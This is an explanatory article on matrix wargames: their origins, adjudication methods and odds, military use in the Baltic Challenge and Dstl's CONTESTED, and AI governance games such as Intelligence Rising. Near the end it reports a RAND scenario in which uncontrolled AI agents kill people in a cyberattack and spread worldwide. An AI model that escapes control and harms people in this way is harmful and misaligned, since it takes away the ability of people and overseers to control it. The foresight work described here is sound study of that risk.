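# Matrix games: argument-based wargaming in defence and AI foresight

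## How a matrix game works and where it came from

A matrix game is a wargame with very few rules. The players take the parts of governments, armies, movements or individuals in a conflict. On each turn, a player makes an argument, which consists of an action, its intended result and the reasons it should work. The other players may object. An umpire, a vote or a dice roll then decides whether the action succeeds, a step wargamers call adjudication, and the next player starts from the new situation. Hobbyists developed the form in the late 1980s, and military colleges, intelligence analysts and civilian trainers have since adopted it. Because there is no rulebook to consult, the results depend heavily on who judges the arguments and how.

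In game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, "matrix game" has a different meaning. It is a contest between two players who each choose a move. In UNAM's *Matrix Games*, a set of teaching notes, the analysis does not depend on what the moves are, because a table called the payoff matrix gives the winner and the winnings for every pair of moves. The wargame has no such table, since its players make up their moves as they go. "Matrix" is also part of the name of a software company, Matrix Pro Sims, which supplies computer wargames to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence. Dstl has worked on argument-based games as well, so "Matrix" in a British defence document can refer to the company or to this type of game.

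The matrix game's nearest relative is Kriegsspiel, designed in Prussia in 1824. The two sides sat in separate rooms, and an umpire in a third worked out each clash from detailed rules. Umpires found this laborious, according to the handbook of Wargame Developments (2019), a society of wargame designers, and after 1870 they turned to free Kriegsspiel, in which they ruled by their own sense of what was militarily probable. Wargamers still distinguish rigid adjudication, in which rules determine the result, from free adjudication, in which the umpire decides. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may adjust the result the rules give. A matrix game is as open as free Kriegsspiel, but players must state their reasons aloud, opponents may answer them, and dice often decide the outcome.

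Many hobbyists disliked free Kriegsspiel because it depended on the umpire's whims. Wargame Developments replies that a rulebook also depends on whims, those of its absent writer. The reply has some merit, since someone had to judge how much a hill or a tired battalion was worth before writing the rule. But written rules are more consistent, because an umpire may judge the same move differently the second time.

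### Engle's game of words

Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker who played wargames, wanted a game in which one player could be an entire country. Hayes (1999), in *Matrix gaming newsletter*, recounts that people told him he would need a system of numbers. Engle thought numbers were the wrong tool because he wanted to represent a nation's culture, beliefs and self-image, so he built the game out of words. He took the idea of a framework of concepts from Kant and, from Hegel, the idea that argument and counter-argument can end in agreement.

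The original "matrix" was a list of 27 cues, which ranged from the military (ambush, force march, supply lines) to the emotional (anger, love, shame), with a wild card at the end. Players picked up to five cues and used them to build an argument with an action, a result and up to three reasons. For example, a player might argue that a general in Spain force marches to Madrid and arrives, because the weather is fair, the troops have rested and he knows the route. From the start, someone had to judge such reasons against the situation in the game. Wargame Developments points out that if it is February and the army has just fought a hard battle, at least two of those reasons are very weak and the odds should fall.

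In 1991 Bob Cordery, who ran some of the first British games, and Tim Price staged a Peninsular War game for seven players with a pack of 54 cue cards. They found that the pattern of action, result and three reasons worked, and that after a couple of turns nobody needed the cards. Cordery replaced them with a laminated list, which Engle adopted too. Cordery tells the story on his blog, Wargaming Miscellany, and Engle confirmed it in the comments. The word "matrix" has since changed meaning. Engle now uses it for the information in a scenario that prompts players' ideas, while Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* applies it to the players' shared picture of the game world, including everything earlier arguments have added.

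Engle set out the idea of the matrix game in May 1988, in an article on "verbal analysis wargaming" for *The Nugget*, the journal of Wargame Developments, and coined the name in a second article that July. The group's members tried the game at their conference that year, and Hayes lists two games from 1988, *Banana Republic* and *Russian Civil War*. Some accounts date the matrix game to 1992 because Engle published *Campaign in a Day*, a set of booklets with rules and ready-made scenarios, that year. He regards the 1992 version as the fullest development of the original game.

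British hobbyists did much of the work of spreading matrix games. Until 1993 the games stayed largely inside Wargame Developments. That year Cordery, Price and others took Engle's *Save Gordon!*, about the British in the Sudan, to two public shows, and a magazine printed it in 1994. Cordery remembers mainstream designers scorning the idea. In one game, a player on the Sudanese side argued that the failure of a Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London and that its successor had ordered a withdrawal. The umpire took this seriously. The British players defeated the argument, but under the rules of the day doing so used up their own arguments for the turn, and their campaign did not advance.

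### One turn, step by step

The main handbook today is Tom Mouat's *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020). Mouat, a British Army major who teaches simulation at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom, has run matrix games since 1988. In *Use Matrix Games in Training*, Domaingue recommends Mouat's free guide to trainers who want to experiment.

A game opens with a briefing. Mouat prefers six to eight roles, each with a brief of no more than a page written from that role's point of view. In serious games, he has the players work out their own objectives from the brief. The first player then makes an argument. It may concern anything relevant, including the enemy's morale or the weather, but it should contain only one action, because choosing what matters most is part of what the players learn.

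John Curry, a lecturer at Bath Spa University, gives an example in the Naval War College Review's *Spring 2020 Full Issue* (2020), in an article mainly about a game called Baltic Challenge. Player A will reassure the Baltic states by harassing enemy submarines, and offers four reasons:

- three frigates are deployed and available;
- their captains and crews have long experience of hunting submarines;
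- electronic intelligence has revealed how the enemy deploys;
- the weather is fine.

Player B's one objection is that frigates trailing submarines openly will be detected, and the submarines will take countermeasures. The umpire weighs the two sides and announces a chance of success, for which Curry gives no figure. Player A's four reasons address only whether the frigates can find and follow submarines. Before ruling, an alert umpire might ask whether this would reassure anyone in Tallinn or Riga, which was the result Player A wanted.

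Players state their objections once, as in a court of law, and Mouat cuts off any further debate. He does this because the game must move fast enough for players to live with their earlier decisions, and because long discussions let the loudest players dominate. After the ruling, the umpire records the change with a counter on the map or a line on a flip chart. A success stands until another argument undoes it, and players can cite it later as an established fact. For instance, if Player A's patrols succeed, another player may use them as a reason in an argument two turns later.

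Then the next player speaks, ideally an opponent, so that players respond to one another's moves. At the end of a round the umpire adds consequences that nobody has dealt with, such as refugees from a battle, and the players get a short break to bargain in private. A player who wants to influence a prime minister played by someone else has to persuade that person directly instead of making an argument as a move. Mouat advises at least six rounds of up to half an hour each, enough for two cycles of action, reaction and counter-action.

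The debrief comes last. Players step out of their roles, read out their objectives and say why they think they succeeded or failed. Curry attributes much of a serious game's value to the debrief and treats the play as preparation for a focused discussion.

### Ways to rule on an argument

Many arguments need no ruling, because Mouat lets an action succeed if nobody objects or the case is compelling. An action can therefore succeed because nobody at the table knows enough to object. If no one had known how submarines respond to pursuit, Player A's action with the frigates would have succeeded unchallenged.

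The simplest way to settle a contested argument is to let the umpire decide. The umpire is nearly always a person, though researchers have begun to try AI systems. An umpire can keep events in line with research or doctrine, which helps when the players know little about the subject. But in Mouat's experience, the game can then feel scripted, and players who credit the outcome to the umpire learn less from their own decisions. For technical questions, such as whether a particular hacking attack is possible, he would ask a panel of experts.

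Early umpires usually graded the strength of an argument, and the player then rolled one die. In the version Hayes gives, a very strong argument succeeded on 2 or more, a strong one on 3 or more, an average one on 4 or more, a weak one on 5 or more and a very weak one only on a 6, while a stupid argument got no roll. Balagan's *Engle Matrix Game as a Wargaming Campaign* adds an "irrefutable" grade that cannot fail. Each grade changes the chance of success by about 17 percentage points, so two umpires who differ by one grade give the same argument noticeably different odds. Engle's oldest rules settled rival arguments by sudden death, in which every player rolled for their own argument, those who failed dropped out, and the last one left came true.

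Many recreational games now count reasons instead. Under the rule in Mouat's handbook, the player rolls two dice, adds 1 for each strong reason in favour, subtracts 1 for each strong reason against, and needs a total of 7 or more. An evenly balanced argument succeeds 58% of the time, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls total 7 or more. Mouat accepts this bias towards success because it keeps the story moving. When he wants exactly 50%, he uses a red die and a green die and counts a 7 as a failure if the red die is higher.

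| Reasons for, minus reasons against | Total needed on the dice | Ways out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |
| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 92% |
| +4 | 3 or more | 35 | 97% |

Curry's frigate example can illustrate this scoring, although he did not score it this way. Four reasons against one objection leave a net +3, so the action succeeds on a roll of 4 or more, which happens 33 times in 36. If Player A splits the second reason into two, experienced captains and experienced crews, the chance of failure falls from 3 in 36 to 1 in 36, even though the plan is no better. The count also ignores how reasons depend on each other, so an objection that would defeat the whole plan if true subtracts one point, the same as a quibble.

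Mouat warns against "a laundry list of trivial reasons" and old reasons in new words. His remedy is for the umpire to weigh reasons as well as count them, so that a compelling reason might score two and several feeble ones together only one. This is sensible, but it makes the score depend on the umpire's judgement again. If an umpire reduced Player A's case to two solid reasons and gave the objection double weight, the net score would be zero and the chance of success would fall from 92% to 58%.

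Some participants refuse to roll dice. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides for a wargaming conference, lists among the causes an association with children's games and a failure to tell risk from gambling. The usual alternative is voting. A show of hands works if everyone votes together, or at least if the most senior people vote last. Mouat prefers three cards, for agree, disagree and not sure, because the number of unsure votes helps interpret the result. A narrow win with many unsure votes suggests a measure that few people care about and that will have little effect, whereas a narrow win with hardly any suggests a divisive measure that could provoke a backlash.

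For policy and analytical games he now recommends estimative probability, in which everyone present, including people without a role, independently estimates the chance of success. After the arguments, they each choose a card without further discussion, and all reveal their cards at once. One purpose-made pack, The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017), has seven values: 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. Each card also has a verbal label, such as "almost certainly not" for 10%, "probable" for 50% and "very likely" for 70%. The figures are needed because words are imprecise. Many people would take "probable" to mean better than even, and Mouat notes that English has no adjective that most people understand as a 30% chance.

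Suppose five people put the frigate plan's chance of success at 30, 50, 50, 70 and 90%. The median, or middle value, is 50, so the action succeeds on a roll of 50 or less on percentage dice. The mean would be 58. Mouat prefers the median or the most common value because they are quicker to find. The median is also less sensitive to a single biased vote. If the most hopeful voter goes from 90 to 100 to help a friend, the mean rises to 60 but the median stays at 50. Mouat also suggests that players may have to abstain from voting on their own arguments.

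Five people who all said 50 would produce the same roll as the divided group, but the divided group has a disagreement to explain. The person at 30 may know something about submarines that the person at 90 does not, or the two may have pictured different operations. Mouat has the facilitator discuss extreme estimates briefly. That discussion can be more useful to an analyst than the roll, because it shows where the players disagree, which a single umpire's ruling would have hidden.

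Showing their cards simultaneously stops the voters from copying one another, but they have all just heard the same speeches, so a persuasive player can shift all five estimates together. That moves the median without widening the spread, so the spread doesn't reveal the player's influence. *Matrix games for modern wargaming* (Curry and Price, 2014) quotes with approval Peter Perla, a leading writer on wargaming, who said that in matrix games "knowledge, imagination, and persuasiveness dominate".

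## Military use: the Baltic Challenge game and Dstl's redesign

American officials were gaming political crises long before matrix games existed, but their method was slow. In a typical 1960s exercise, each committee of five to ten people played a country over three days. The committees spent hours discussing their options and outlined a plan, and a game director decided the outcome. Curry (2020) lists complaints that the games had no clear purpose, that nobody could reproduce the results, and that bored players tried strange things just to see what would happen.

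A matrix game is quicker to prepare and to play. British military teachers have used the format to study the wars in Syria, Libya and Iraq, as well as possible wars in the South China Sea and Korea, and intelligence staff have used it too. In Canada, the defence scientist Zegers adapted a matrix game for the people planning marine security at the 2010 Vancouver Olympics (*Matrix Game Methodology*, 2011). The method came from Australia's defence research organisation. In an earlier presentation, Zegers (2010) classed it as a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of a scenario in which participants play roles and make decisions. In Britain, Dstl supported the design of the Matrix Game Construction Kit, which includes the seven-value probability cards.

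*Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016), from Connections UK, a British conference of professional wargamers, lists speed and flexibility among the format's strengths. The weaknesses include a lack of numbers, the need for an experienced facilitator and articulate players, and the fact that a matrix game "doesn't look expensive".

### The Baltic Challenge

Curry's frigate example comes from the Baltic Challenge, which wargamers developed in October 2016 at a meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, an American association of defence analysts. They wanted to see how useful a matrix game was for studying a current event. Groups played it several times at the meeting and on four later occasions in Britain, including one at the Defence Academy in 2017. The players included military personnel, academics and hobbyists.

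At the start of the scenario, Russia has moved Iskander-M missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, into Kaliningrad, the home of its Baltic Fleet. Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of Russia. The missiles have a range of perhaps 600 kilometres, so they threaten all three Baltic states and two-thirds of Poland, and the first could explode without warning. The Baltic states ask NATO for help, which causes tension inside the alliance. NATO's only land route to them is a corridor 65 kilometres wide. The designers expect the conflict to stay short of general war, although a miscalculation could bring it close.

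At least two people play each faction, so they have to agree on a move before they argue for it in front of everyone else. They may revise their objectives if the umpire consents. One team decided to abandon its side's aims and explore a different future, which would have ended the game before the other teams had pursued their own aims. New players get a practice session, after which the umpire resets the clock. Nobody may attribute remarks to individuals afterwards, so officers can try ideas that their organisations might not welcome.

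Each turn represents a few weeks. A team's argument does not have to concern its own forces. In one game, a team argued that an operator on the other side had fired an anti-aircraft missile without authorisation. The missile missed, but such events, which no government chose, usually change the direction of the game. When play ends, the players and the umpire spend an hour discussing how realistic the scenario and the moves were. The players question one another about individual decisions, mostly without the umpire's involvement.

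In every game, the NATO team hopped from crisis to crisis rather than concentrating on a few aims, which players with experience of real confrontations found familiar. The most important recurring result concerned the "gray zone", the range of hostile acts that fall short of triggering Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO players were often unsure how to act in the gray zone and how the opposition would interpret their actions. Curry reports this uncertainty from every run of the game and from every type of player.

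Curry also warns against generalising from anecdotal evidence, even when it comes from several games. He accepts that some NATO policymakers can deal with such situations, but concludes that their understanding has not reached people at the operational level. The games do not provide enough evidence for that conclusion. Some of the players were hobbyists, Curry does not say how many people were unsure, and the designers had set the scenario in the gray zone, so every NATO team spent most of its time there. Some players may also have hesitated because they were unsure what the umpire would allow.

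Curry draws another strong conclusion from a player's remark about Russia's "area denial" weapons, which threaten ships and aircraft that enter the Baltic. The player argued that these weapons matter only in a shooting war. NATO would move in, the player said, and if the Russians fired, Article 5 would apply and everyone would know what to do; if they didn't, NATO would carry on. Curry thinks the game showed that much of the talk about area denial is flawed. The game produced an interesting argument but could not test it, because such weapons are supposed to make a government afraid to send ships in at all, and a player who can lose only a counter has much less to fear than a government does.

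The evidence that the game teaches people something is more direct. Before the first game, a senior person whose work did not focus on the region looked at the map and asked why so many Russians lived in Kaliningrad, evidently unaware that it was part of Russia. Many participants said afterwards that the game had revealed gaps in their knowledge, even though they regularly received intelligence briefings.

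### What the umpire has to balance

A Russian team in the Baltic Challenge wanted to stir up dissent inside the Baltic states. It could do this through months of careful work on social media or by sending in a wave of intelligence agents disguised as tourists. The tourist plan was unlikely to work but militarily possible, so the umpire could allow it and require a high dice roll. If it succeeded, Russia would have a strong body of activists by the end of the first turn instead of several turns later, and later turns would start from that position.

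Ruling out such plans may remove the surprises that make the game worth playing, but allowing them may mean spending the afternoon on an improbable future. If the umpire gives the tourists a 10% chance, they will succeed in about one game in ten, and the players in that game will explore the consequences in detail but learn little about what happens in the other nine. Curry therefore suggests replaying a scenario to generate more futures, and he does not regard any one of them as a prediction.

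Inexperienced players cause a related problem because they tend to underestimate how long things take. One team proposed to take political control of a city in a single turn, and more experienced players objected that it would need several. The discussion turned into an explanation of the game, and the umpire had to intervene to resume play. A game also stalls when players have too few choices. If Russia sets up a blockade and NATO can only go to war or give in, the umpire has to invent a new development.

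The umpire must also decide when to let people talk. Experts like to correct the map, question the forces on it and debate small actions at length. One team began playing a miniature matrix game in its side room before the real one started. These conversations can be more valuable than the next move, but if they go on too long, the story stalls and nobody has to face the consequences of a decision. Curry counts the power to end the game among the umpire's greatest. In one game, the teams had used up their political options and were making very modest arguments, such as a tour by Nordic politicians to raise support for their government. The umpire could begin the debrief or wait in the hope that boredom would produce a new idea.

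The designer influences events even earlier. Refugee counters on the map encourage players to think about humanitarian problems, while large numbers of military units encourage them to fight. The choice of players also matters. Curry doubts that a written brief is enough to make someone think like a foreign decision maker, and cites an experiment in which Chinese students cooperated more than American ones. An experiment on students is weak evidence about governments, but his doubt is reasonable without it. To make the results more credible, he recommends that an expert outside the teams judge whether proposed actions are plausible.

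### Dstl's assessment

Dstl often uses matrix games, and its slides *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) discuss their limits. Dstl values the games in teaching because players quickly see how their choices and dilemmas play out. In analysis, it finds them useful for defining a problem, identifying its variables and eliciting expert judgement, all of which analysts can then examine by other methods. Its criticisms apply to matrix games as its staff have most often seen them, and it accepts that good design can address many of these criticisms.

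Since anything can happen in a matrix game, there is often little data to guide a ruling, and play may continue from an assumption that nobody recognises as false. Games also drift towards the subjects the players know best, so a table of naval officers is likely to produce a naval crisis even if the scenario was about something else. Equal turns overstate the importance of minor actors and understate that of major ones. In the Baltic Challenge, each team makes one argument per turn, so the Nordic politicians' tour took up a turn just as a Russian military move would.

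Dstl also finds that umpires judge similar actions differently between games, and sometimes within one. They have to weigh arguments, interpret dice and describe results on the spot, and their own view of the world influences all three. If nobody records their reasons, analysts cannot work out later why something happened or whether a different assumption would have changed it. These observations come from experienced designers and players, and Dstl gives no figures for how much rulings vary.

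Letting the whole group decide does not necessarily help. Dstl warns that estimative probability can reinforce groupthink. People who speak well and confidently in public also have an advantage, and the format can be daunting for newcomers or anyone whose background differs from the rest of the group. The most senior or most expert person may push out other views. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes the entry "Senior Officer Present". This matters to an analyst because a junior specialist who stays silent may be the only person who knows that a plan cannot work.

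Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, defended free argument in a talk included in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*. He recommends matrix-style games for small groups and for new subjects, where nobody knows what numbers to put into a model. He also considers them transparent, because everyone hears the experts debate. Dstl complains that the games are opaque to an analyst who arrives later and finds only the result. A good record of the debate would answer much of that complaint.

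Sepinsky's main argument is harder to answer. People are poor at predicting their own future decisions, and he thinks this error is so large that a more accurate combat model does little to make the game's story more accurate. If he is right, consistent rulings will make games easier to compare but not much closer to what would really happen.

### CONTESTED

In 2021 Dstl began looking for a strategic game that would keep some of the speed and flexibility of a matrix game but produce results that analysts could compare. It also wanted officials to be able to play without a wargaming expert in the room, including during a crisis. The result was CONTESTED, which Dstl describes as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication".

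The game comes with four scenarios and gives players personal objectives and different starting conditions. Players consult an extensive list of actions and submit their orders on forms, which also serve as a record for analysts. The person running the game then looks up each action in a booklet that gives its chance of success, its possible effects and text describing the outcome. An experienced adjudicator may elaborate on the text. Military conflict has a separate phase, and players differ in their ability to raise and deploy forces.

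Dstl calls the system for determining outcomes in CONTESTED "four box" adjudication. Mouat (2013) had used the name in *The 4-Box Approach* for a way of settling critical events in games that test a military plan. He thought planners often found a sound probability of success but spent too little time on what success or failure would look like. In one of his examples, a patrol stops a vehicle carrying a terrorist bomb. The patrol may capture the bomb intact, or the bomb may explode at the roadside, and a planner needs to know which of these counts as success. Dstl does not say whether CONTESTED follows Mouat's version.

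The booklet makes rulings much more consistent. In an ordinary matrix game, the frigate plan's chance of success depended heavily on how the umpire weighed the reasons. In CONTESTED, each listed action has the same stated odds whoever presents it, so an eloquent speaker gains less. The designers also had time to deliberate, and they tested the outcomes through peer review, expert judgement and extensive playtesting. Anyone who disagrees with the odds can find them in the booklet and change them.

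However, Dstl goes too far when it claims that this eliminates the risk of bias and inaccurate assumptions that comes with ruling on the spot. The designers' own assumptions are now in the booklet, and a mistake there will recur in every game. Dstl acknowledges that it designed the outcomes to drive play towards certain situations and away from others. If ten games of CONTESTED all end in a similar standoff, an analyst has to find out whether the players or the designers caused it. The booklet at least lets the analyst check this by changing the odds and running the game again.

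CONTESTED gives players less freedom than a matrix game. Dstl says they still have a lot of latitude, but they choose from a list, and its designers might not have thought of agents disguised as tourists or a missile fired without orders. Players' reasons also matter less because the odds are fixed. In a matrix game, an expert who explains why a plan would fail changes the odds, and the analyst learns from the explanation. With CONTESTED, the organisers would have to collect that explanation separately. CONTESTED therefore suits comparisons between games better than the early work of defining a problem, for which Dstl still recommends matrix games.

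Games can end differently even when rulings are consistent. In *Wargaming Insights from UK PONI-Dstl Event for Early Career Professionals*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes a session with a nuclear version of CONTESTED. Three teams started from the same scenario and reached different outcomes, which RUSI attributes to the diversity of the players' thinking. Chance could explain much of the difference. If three teams each try an action with a 50% chance of success, they all get the same result only a quarter of the time. It would take many more games to separate the players' influence from luck.

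CONTESTED was still in use when RUSI's *Introduction to Nuclear Deterrence Wargaming* (2026) invited people without wargaming experience to another nuclear session. Dstl has since moved further towards games that need no facilitator. In September 2026 it launched *Defending Defender*, a boxed game of this kind about the contest for public opinion after Russia tried to disrupt the passage of a British warship, HMS Defender, near Crimea in 2021. It takes two to eight players about 45 minutes. Around 1,500 people tried the prototype on training courses, and the finished game is going to 15 NATO nations. It is meant to teach strategic communications, and a fixed set of lessons is less of a drawback in teaching than in research.

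Dstl also helped to develop the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, according to Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024). In a booklet on game design, the Hub tells designers to start with a gap in knowledge, turn it into a research question and confirm that a game can address it. They should also form hypotheses and choose their methods of analysis. These steps address a problem that better adjudication cannot fix, because consistent rulings are of little use if the game does not suit the question.

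### The umpire as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, had made a more fundamental criticism of umpires ten years before Dstl's slides. In a conventional battle, he argued, an umpire can use physics and records of past fighting to work out what could happen. But there are hardly any past cases of something like information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, so the umpire has to decide what outcomes are possible, which one occurs and what each team learns about it. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *The Diabolus in Machina of War Gaming* that this much power makes the umpire the dominant player.

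Expert advisers do not solve this, because nobody has much expertise in a war that has never happened. Downes-Martin asks why any advisers who do know more than the players are not playing themselves. He also cites psychological research showing that experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events that involve luck. Senior officers and officials, who are most likely to be invited to adjudicate, may therefore be confident about questions they are not qualified to answer.

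He is equally sceptical about treating the players' decisions as forecasts, because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and often explain it wrongly. Beliefs are more stable and can survive strong contrary evidence, so he proposes that analysts study what participants believe and how they interpret one another's moves. When Japanese officers wargamed the Midway operation in 1942, they discounted the possibility that American carriers would appear on their flank, as they later did in the battle. The game could not have predicted the carriers' position, but an analyst who asked why the officers dismissed the possibility might have exposed a dangerous belief.

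By this standard, the most useful result of the Baltic Challenge is the NATO players' uncertainty about how Russia would read their actions, regardless of the dice results for the frigates. Downes-Martin would have every team write down the message it meant to send and the one it received. He would ask the umpire the same questions and analyse the answers in the same way. A 2009 deterrence game at the Naval War College compared the teams' messages and beliefs but did not study the adjudicators as players, so it did not test the more distinctive half of his proposal. He says only that beliefs are "possibly more reliable" guides than decisions.

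The British military has adopted part of this approach. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) covers games about changing people's attitudes and behaviour, a subject on which umpires have few firm facts. The Ministry warns that flawed adjudication can lead to false lessons and strategic miscalculation. It considers expert judgement opaque and inconsistent, but thinks nobody has yet developed sufficiently trusted rules for influence. The same caution applies to CONTESTED where its booklet gives odds on how a population will react.

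The Ministry's answer is to use several methods of adjudication. Citing Downes-Martin, it wants organisers to collect data from adjudicators as rigorously as from players, and it suggests that the two groups swap roles when a game is repeated. Adjudicators should record their reasons and how confident they are. A red team, whose job is to challenge assumptions, should examine the process and the rulings, and turning points should get extra attention.

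In the Baltic Challenge, two umpires could rule separately on the disguised agents, then explain any difference before anyone rolls the dice. The Ministry expects control of an influence game to take more deliberation than usual, and it assigns the work to a controller, a facilitator, a lead analyst, a lead adjudicator and a lead red teamer, although one person may fill several roles. Doing all of this for every argument would take away much of the speed that made matrix games attractive, so organisers would probably have to reserve it for the few rulings on which the rest of the game depends.

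## Games about AI governance: Intelligence Rising and its relation to matrix games

Umpires have even less evidence to judge by in games about advanced AI, because the events in these games have never happened. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build AI that could transform society. Each game simulates several years, sometimes more than a decade.

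Shahar Avin of Cambridge University and two Oxford researchers first tried the game in July 2017 as a free role-play. By 2020 the designers had held over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020). Players could take almost any role, from president to campaigner, and attempt anything. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated and then chose private and public actions. The facilitator, also the umpire, decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator, and described the new state of the world.

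The designers wanted actions that were realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, and 10,000 Chinese settlers due on Mars. The facilitator had decided both how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had. Avin and colleagues struggled to identify patterns across such varied games, so they began to add rules.

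### The structured game

The first structured version, from 2019, had eight roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the American president and defence secretary, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. Each organisation had a limited supply of "talent" to divide among research projects and products, and rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. A technology tree showed which advances had to come before others.

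The designers moved the game online in 2020 and simplified the tree to two lines of research, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Each turn represents two years. The teams first negotiate, then each writes two policy actions in its own words and allocates its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may keep either choice secret. The facilitator resolves everything at once, dealing with secret actions in private.

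The method of resolution depends on the action:

- Research follows the technology tree and the capacity a team has committed to it.
- For policy actions, the facilitator uses judgement, the teams' power scores and dice. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra check for opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's to represent a legal challenge.
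- A dice roll decides American elections every second turn, with allowances for matters such as unemployment and foreign interference.
- After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put effort into verification.
- At the end, each team that deploys "radically transformative AI" rolls to see whether its system is safe. The term means AI that changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did.

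Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no target numbers for these rolls and acknowledge that facilitators varied in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of advanced systems. The adjudication is therefore semi-rigid, since research follows fixed rules but facilitators have wide discretion over politics.

### How far it is a matrix game

As in a matrix game, players invent their own policy actions, bargain with one another and depend on an umpire's judgement. But the published rules do not require teams to give reasons for their actions, nor do they let opponents object before the ruling. Opponents often could not object anyway, because teams commit to their actions simultaneously and may act in secret.

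Suppose the Chinese team tries to steal Alphabet's research. In a matrix game, the team would announce the operation and explain why it should work, and Alphabet's player might reply that the laboratory had just moved its most valuable files offline. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can decide the outcome privately, using the teams' cyber power and a dice roll, and Alphabet may learn of the theft only when a rival catches up. This secrecy is realistic, but the facilitator has to know enough about laboratory security to judge the attempt without hearing Alphabet's objections.

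Its designers call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, and the rules fit that label better than "matrix game". They use "matrix game" differently from Engle, to mean a game in which the umpire uses matrices to judge claims, for instance by scoring an action against the resources a player holds or commits to it. Engle's matrix was a list of words, and he designed his game to avoid such numbers. Under the designers' definition, Intelligence Rising, with its power scores, is closer to a matrix game than Engle's own design is. When they suggest that a longer "matrix" exercise could be useful to policymakers, they probably do not mean Engle's format.

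### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence is mainly the memories of the facilitators, who had completed a record form for only 17 of the games and written client reports for about a quarter. A researcher who was not a facilitator gave each of them their own forms to reread. The three then separately listed the insights and recurring events they considered important, and grouped their answers in a joint session.

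When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of the game telling governments that AI safety mattered, then cut corners near the end. Some players agreed to pause development at an earlier stage, and those games often went better. But no team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI ever delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

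Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which was hard to achieve. Governments that waited until the last turns to negotiate usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually cheated. The facilitators came to believe that a treaty also needs to guarantee that rival states will keep their autonomy afterwards, because a state that expects to lose it has a reason to attack first.

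Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Often one bloc had more cyber power while the other led in research, so a successful theft on the final turn could change the outcome of the race. Players who had neglected security found that years of successful research had mostly benefited a competitor.

Some of these patterns come at least partly from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies outrun governments unless governments acted early, and a government has only two policy actions every two years, so it is not surprising that government players were slow and reactive. It is more informative that they seldom adapted, even after the same cycle had repeated several times. The check on treaties also makes cheating more likely, because the facilitator suggests it to teams that may not have considered it. A team that cheats on the last turn has no later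 turns in which the loss of trust can hurt it.

The safety roll has a similar effect. Several teams often deployed their systems on the final turn, and the story ended badly if any one system was unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, three separate deployments would all be safe only 51% of the time. Races would therefore look dangerous in this game even if racing didn't make any individual system less safe.

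The refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the rules, because many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and knew the risks. Still, each team had victory conditions to pursue, and deploying an unsafe system in a game does no real harm.

The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the actions and helped write the analysis. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions and regularly compared notes, so their recollections are not independent. Their players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America. The players' backgrounds matter most for the finding that, in the games, China behaved more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. The facilitators say that years of such games have made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if a treaty protects Western autonomy.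 The games are poor evidence for that view, because they show how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators themselves doubt that players who portray a country confidently do so accurately.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, avoids some of these problems by giving the umpire much less to decide. In its "Day After" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior officials who must advise the US president on a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in all. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The second and final turn is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading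 worldwide.

The second turn follows a prepared script, so nobody has to rule on whether the players' first response worked. The analysts collect the players' disagreements and requests instead. In every run, the players' response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. They could not easily do both, so they looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating compromised data centres, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis.

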